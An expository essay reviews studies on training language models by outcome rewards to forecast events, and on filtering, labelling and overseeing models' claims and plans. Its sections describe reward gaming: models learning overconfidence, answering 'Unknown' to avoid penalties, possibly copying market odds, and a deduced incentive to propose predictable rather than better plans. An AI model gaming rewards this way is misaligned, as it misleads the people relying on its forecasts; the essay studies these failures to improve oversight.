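In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and later added 100,000 questions written by a language model. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the larger gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. Chandak and colleagues used about 52,000 questions from news articles. These questions had short written answers, such as the name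 of Ukraine's next prime minister.

Each evening for eight days, the system in *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three small models search the web and forecast 500 events due the next day. The following evening, it collected the outcomes and updated the models.

| Study | Time between forecast and outcome | What improved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turtel and colleagues | Varied; the forecast date was random within each market's life | Brier score, from 0.215 to 0.190 |
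| Thinking Machines | Varied; events due by a stated date | Metaculus score, from 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) |
| Chandak and colleagues | News stopped a month before the outcome | Accuracy and calibration; an 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b |
| Han and colleagues | One day | Accuracy, Brier score and calibration |

These gains are real but need qualification. The score of 0.190 in Turtel and colleagues' study combines seven forecasts per question, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. It was better than the 0.202 of OpenAI's o1 but worse than the market price's 0.151. Mantic's model slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro on a tournament from the second quarter of 2025, but its training questions ran until December 2025, so their outcomes may have taught the model something about the test period. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by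 making every test forecast later than the last training outcome.

In *FutureWorld*, the models could find prediction market prices on the web, so they may have learned partly to look up the odds. The system also discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find an outcome in time. A model trained this way gets no practice on events whose outcomes are recorded late or incompletely.

The method has become fairly routine. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* gives developers a recipe that makes two passes through 1,024 questions, with most of the improvement coming in the first pass.

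### How outcome training goes wrong

A proper score rewards honest probabilities only if the training method preserves the size of the rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model samples two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. The forecast of 1 scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't. On average it scores 0.01 lower, so training should favour 0.9.

But GRPO, a common training method, divides the differences between rewards on each question by their standard deviation. With two forecasts, this makes the gain for the better one as large as the loss for the other. The forecast of 1 gets the higher reward nine times out of ten, so training favours certainty. In Turtel and colleagues' study, 39.3% of forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the probability scale with this division, compared with 7.9% without it. Without the division, though, the model sometimes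 produced gibberish or switched languages, so the researchers added penalties for both.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, tried to train a model to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games, but rewarding it on the actual outcome did not work. They warn that such rewards degrade calibration in practice. Calibration did improve in *FutureWorld*, so this does not always happen, but a proper score alone does not guarantee success.

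Outcome rewards can also teach a model to avoid answering. For written answers, Chandak and colleagues first tried a version of the Brier score that gives a right answer 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q², where q is the model's stated confidence. If the model's best guess has a chance c of being right and the model reports q = c, it scores c² on average. A guess with a 10% chance scores only 0.01, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The trained model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding a point for each right answer raised the average score of a 10% guess to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

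### Does the skill carry over?

Some of the improvement from training carries over to other kinds of questions. The models in *FutureWorld* were trained only on yes-or-no questions but also improved on multiple-choice and numerical forecasts. Chandak and colleagues' model became better calibrated on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge and reasoning rather than forecasting. But even a change of format can prevent a gain. Training only on questions with written answers did not improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus.

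The evidence on longer horizons is indirect. Chandak and colleagues tested forecasts of events up to 2028 for coherence because nobody could yet score their accuracy. Their paper reports a 44% improvement, measured by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from inconsistencies in the forecasts. The team's post, *OpenForecaster*, reports a 15% improvement and a 46% rise in violations of the negation rule. Neither improvement shows that the long-term forecasts became more accurate.

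None of the four studies tested counterfactual claims or strategic judgments. Chandak and colleagues also left out long written forecasts because they did not know how to grade them. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that skill on checkable questions would carry over to these tasks. It compared rewards from a program that verifies answers with those from a reward model, which judges their quality. The verifier's rewards brought only limited gains on open-ended tasks, whatever prompts the researchers used. The study covered mathematics, code and chat, so it is only weak evidence about forecasting.

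### What a filter should do with unverified claims

A filter that blocks every unverified claim would reduce the December briefing to claim (a), that the bank held its rate in November. This would prevent the model from presenting a guess as a fact, but a committee that sets interest rates also needs forecasts.

A filter could instead block only the claims that the checker refutes and pass unverified ones without flagging them. The reader would then get all four claims. If the briefing also carried a "verified" mark, the reader might assume that someone had checked the March forecast.

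A third approach keeps only claims in which the model has enough confidence. *Think Through Uncertainty* does this and shows the confidence score beside each claim it keeps. The method suits facts better than forecasts. If the model gives a 60% chance that the bank will cut rates in March, a threshold of 0.8 would remove both that claim and the claim that the bank will not cut, which has a 40% chance. The reader would see no forecast for March, although 60% may be an excellent one.

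The confidence scores are also only moderately informative. On FactBench, a correct claim had about a 67% chance of getting a higher score than an incorrect one, compared with 50% if the scores were random. The same score also means different things for different claims. If the model is 60% sure of November's rate, someone should look it up, but the March decision can't be looked up.

Labelling claims by kind avoids much of this confusion. For the briefing, the labels might look like this:

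| Claim | Label | What to show beside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) The bank held its rate in November | Checked fact | The record and the date of the check |
| (b) It will cut in March | Forecast | A probability, the date of the decision and the model's past scores |
| (c) A June cut would have lowered unemployment | Derived from stated assumptions | The economic model and its main assumption |
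| (d) Cutting now is its best course | Value judgment, resting on forecasts | The bank's aims, their weights and the forecasts that decide the choice |

The label on claim (c) is justified only if someone has derived the claim from a model. Claim (d) needs to be split into facts, forecasts and values. A classifier will sometimes assign the wrong label, and presenting a forecast as a checked fact would do more harm than leaving it unlabelled.

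Readers may misunderstand the labels. The experiment by Law and colleagues supports showing the basis of a claim, but it did not test "verified" marks on answers that were only partly checked. Developers should test such marks by asking readers which claims they think the checker confirmed.

If developers later train a model on the answers that passed a filter, the filter acts as a reward and creates the same incentives. The imitation training by Chen and colleagues worked much like this. It kept only the most accurate of ten answers, and the model then gave fewer facts.

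### Overseeing a model that proposes plans

Suppose a model advises the central bank to cut its rate now and supports the plan with 20 claims. A checker confirms 18 of them, about past rates, inflation and the law. The other two are that the government will probably restrain its spending after a cut, and that cutting is therefore better than holding the rate steady. Reporting that the checker verified 90% of the claims would be true but misleading, because the choice depends on the two it didn't confirm.

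With the scores used earlier, cutting beats holding only if the chance of government restraint after a cut is above 0.5. The 18 confirmed claims could all be true whether that chance is above or below 0.5. An overseer therefore needs to know which claims would change the recommendation if they were false, and how much each forecast would have to shift to change it. The overseer can then get separate forecasts of government restraint from people or models that did not write the plan.

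Reading the model's reasoning is a weaker check. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning can seem coherent even when its earlier steps do not support its conclusion. They consider this particularly hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made.

Outcome training could also bias the model's plans. An honest forecast receives an average Brier reward of about −0.05 if the event has a 95% chance of happening, and −0.24 if it has a 60% chance. If developers reward a model only for forecasting the results of its own plans, it can do best by proposing plans with predictable results, even if riskier plans would be better for the bank. This is a deduction rather than an experimental finding. Developers could reduce this bias by training the forecaster separately, on questions that the planning model did not choose.

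### Is judgment falling behind?

These problems will grow if models improve faster at checkable tasks than at judgment. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes early tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the facts and calculations in a model's plans will improve faster than its judgments about which option to choose, and the plans may look more reliable than they are.

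The rejected papers are evidence of a gap, but one round of tests can't show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

Some evidence points the other way. The best AI forecasters have caught up with professionals on Metaculus, where questions often call for judgment. But those questions all eventually get definite answers, so forecasts are easier to check than plans. *Where and What to Reward?* also found that training on open-ended prompts with a reward model improved open-ended answers, and improved mathematics nearly as much as training on checked mathematics problems did. Part of the gap may therefore come from what developers choose to reward. However, that study used models with at most 8 billion parameters and scored single replies, which are very different from a research project or an economic plan.
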